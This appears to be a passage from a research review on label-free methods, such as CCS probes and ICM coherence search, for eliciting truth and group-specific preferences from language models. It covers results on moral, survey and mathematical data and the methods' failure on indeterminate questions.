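Canavan and colleagues hoped to fix these problems in two ways. One was to add supervision from an easier task, by training a probe partly with the CCS loss on the hard, unlabelled problems and partly with gold labels on claims about which of two numbers is larger. The unlabelled data should show which concepts are salient, and the easy labels should help select the one that corresponds to truth.

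The other approach was to combine many predictors, in case one of the less obvious ones tracks the truth. The team took a weighted sum of the scores of 128 or 256 probes, some in random directions and others along the main directions in which the activations vary. They weighted each probe by either its agreement with the other probes or its accuracy on the easy task.

Combining probes of the second type avoided the influence of political leaning on LIAR, but not the influence of toxicity in the news comments. No method was reliable across all the tests. Any version that uses the easy task also needs labels, although labels for such simple claims take almost no effort to produce.

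### No single standard

When people disagree about what is good, the right label for a comparison can differ from person to person. Experiments with moral questions show that this is easy to miss in a dataset. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei ran ICM on 2,024 everyday moral judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Its labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models, and fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

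ICM was also tested on the ETHICS collection, which includes only items on which annotators largely agreed (for example, four out of five). Its labels for everyday moral judgements were 86% accurate with Llama 3.1 8B. These results show that a model can recover moral views that most of the annotators shared. ETHICS excludes the contested cases, where the lack of a single standard would matter.

ICM did worst on the comparison part of ETHICS, where its accuracy was 60% with Llama 3.1 8B and 82% with the 70B version. One question is whether a game of hide-and-seek is more pleasant when it makes a younger brother giggle or when it tires him out enough to nap without whining. Posing a question as a comparison doesn't make it easy, even if most annotators agree on the answer.

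#### Fixing whose standard applies

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, kept the disagreement and restored a unique label by treating each group separately. A survey question such as whether the government should do more to reduce inequality has no answer that everyone accepts, but survey data can show which answer is most common in Turkey. Mahbub et al. ran ICM separately for each group, or persona, and used the resulting labels as examples in the prompt. The table compares the results with those from using gold labels for the same examples, on Llama 3.1 70B.

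| Dataset | Task | ICM | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Predict a country's most common survey answer | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | Do the same for Democrats, Republicans and Independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Predict which reply a type of user prefers | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | Write a reply that represents a political group | 4.29 out of 5 | 4.44 out of 5 |

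OvertonBench is the closest to an open-ended task. ICM labelled existing answers to political questions as representative of a group or not. The model then wrote new answers using those labelled representative as examples, and a language model scored the new answers. These scores correlated strongly with human ratings (0.88), so this is reasonable evidence that labels found through coherence can help with free text.

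Mahbub and colleagues also corrupted ICM's labels at random, keeping the labels' accuracy the same but making them less coherent. On the two surveys, this lowered the model's accuracy by about eight points. Wen and colleagues had found the same in mathematics, so the advantage of coherent mistakes over random ones doesn't depend on questions having an objective answer.

The method worked less well for some groups. Examples from ICM brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or American Independents, and accuracy for Brazil fell. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that pretraining data covers some populations poorly. Independents may pose a different problem, because people who share only a lack of party loyalty needn't have a coherent set of views.

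A few human labels can raise ICM's accuracy substantially. For Nigeria, the team supplied the true answers to the four questions on which ICM was least certain, one in each of four runs, and then ran the search again. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with 42% when the four labeled questions were chosen at random. Four answers can hardly have taught the model much about Nigeria, so they may have moved the search from one coherent set of answers to another. The team used a single random seed in these runs, so some of the difference may be luck.

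These results also support what Farquhar and colleagues predicted. The same search finds two coherent sets of answers to the same questions, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. Coherence doesn't favour either set, so which one the search finds depends on the group named in the prompt. If the prompt names no group, whose standard the labels follow depends on the model's own leanings, and the score gives no sign that there was a choice.

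### No answer

Sometimes neither label is right, for example when two replies are equally good or when evidence can't settle a claim. The model should be just as unsure when a question has a unique answer that it can't know, such as what the weather will be tomorrow.

Using Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues tested whether label-free methods recognise such cases. They mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and political claims in between.

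The team used two measures. One was the probability that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The other, relative confidence, compares how widely the scores spread on each kind of claim:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

Here $G$ and $P$ are the scores on GSM8K solutions and political claims, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. Suppose half the solutions score +2 and half −2, so their variance is 4. If the political claims are also split evenly between +2 and −2, relative confidence is 50%. If they are split evenly between +0.5 and −0.5, it is 94%, and if they all score 0, it is 100%.

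Some methods ranked the solutions well, with probabilities above 0.8, but relative confidence was below 60% for every label-free method. If the average scores on political claims and mathematics are equal, a relative confidence of 60% means that scores on political claims spread about 82% as widely as those on mathematics. So either the methods scored political claims, such as those about gun rights, nearly as decisively as mathematics, or they gave the two kinds of claim very different average scores.

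Some probes learned to separate mathematics from politics, which is a salient difference in a collection that contains only these two subjects. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that such a mixture is unrealistic. Bootstrapping failed in a more revealing way, by classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

One would expect this from a method that feeds its own labels back as examples. A slight initial lean towards liberal answers means that more of them are marked true, and these examples then make the next liberal answer look true as well. The finished labels are highly predictable from one another. ICM would probably give them a high score too, since mutual predictability is higher when labels are confident. With the usual weight of 50, a claim whose label has a 50% probability given all the others lowers the score by 35 points, whereas one with a 95% probability lowers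 it by less than 3.

ICM's search can leave a claim undecided by rejecting a label that lowers the score too much. This could help with isolated claims that fit no pattern, but it wouldn't help with political claims, which become easy to label once the existing labels favor one side.

A third label, "indeterminate", would let a method express the right answer. Canavan and colleagues made this label available to the model in a comparison run that used gold labels. Without gold labels, adding it would bring back the problem that ruled out ties between responses, because a search could mark every claim indeterminate, and the labels would then be free of contradictions and perfectly predictable from one another.
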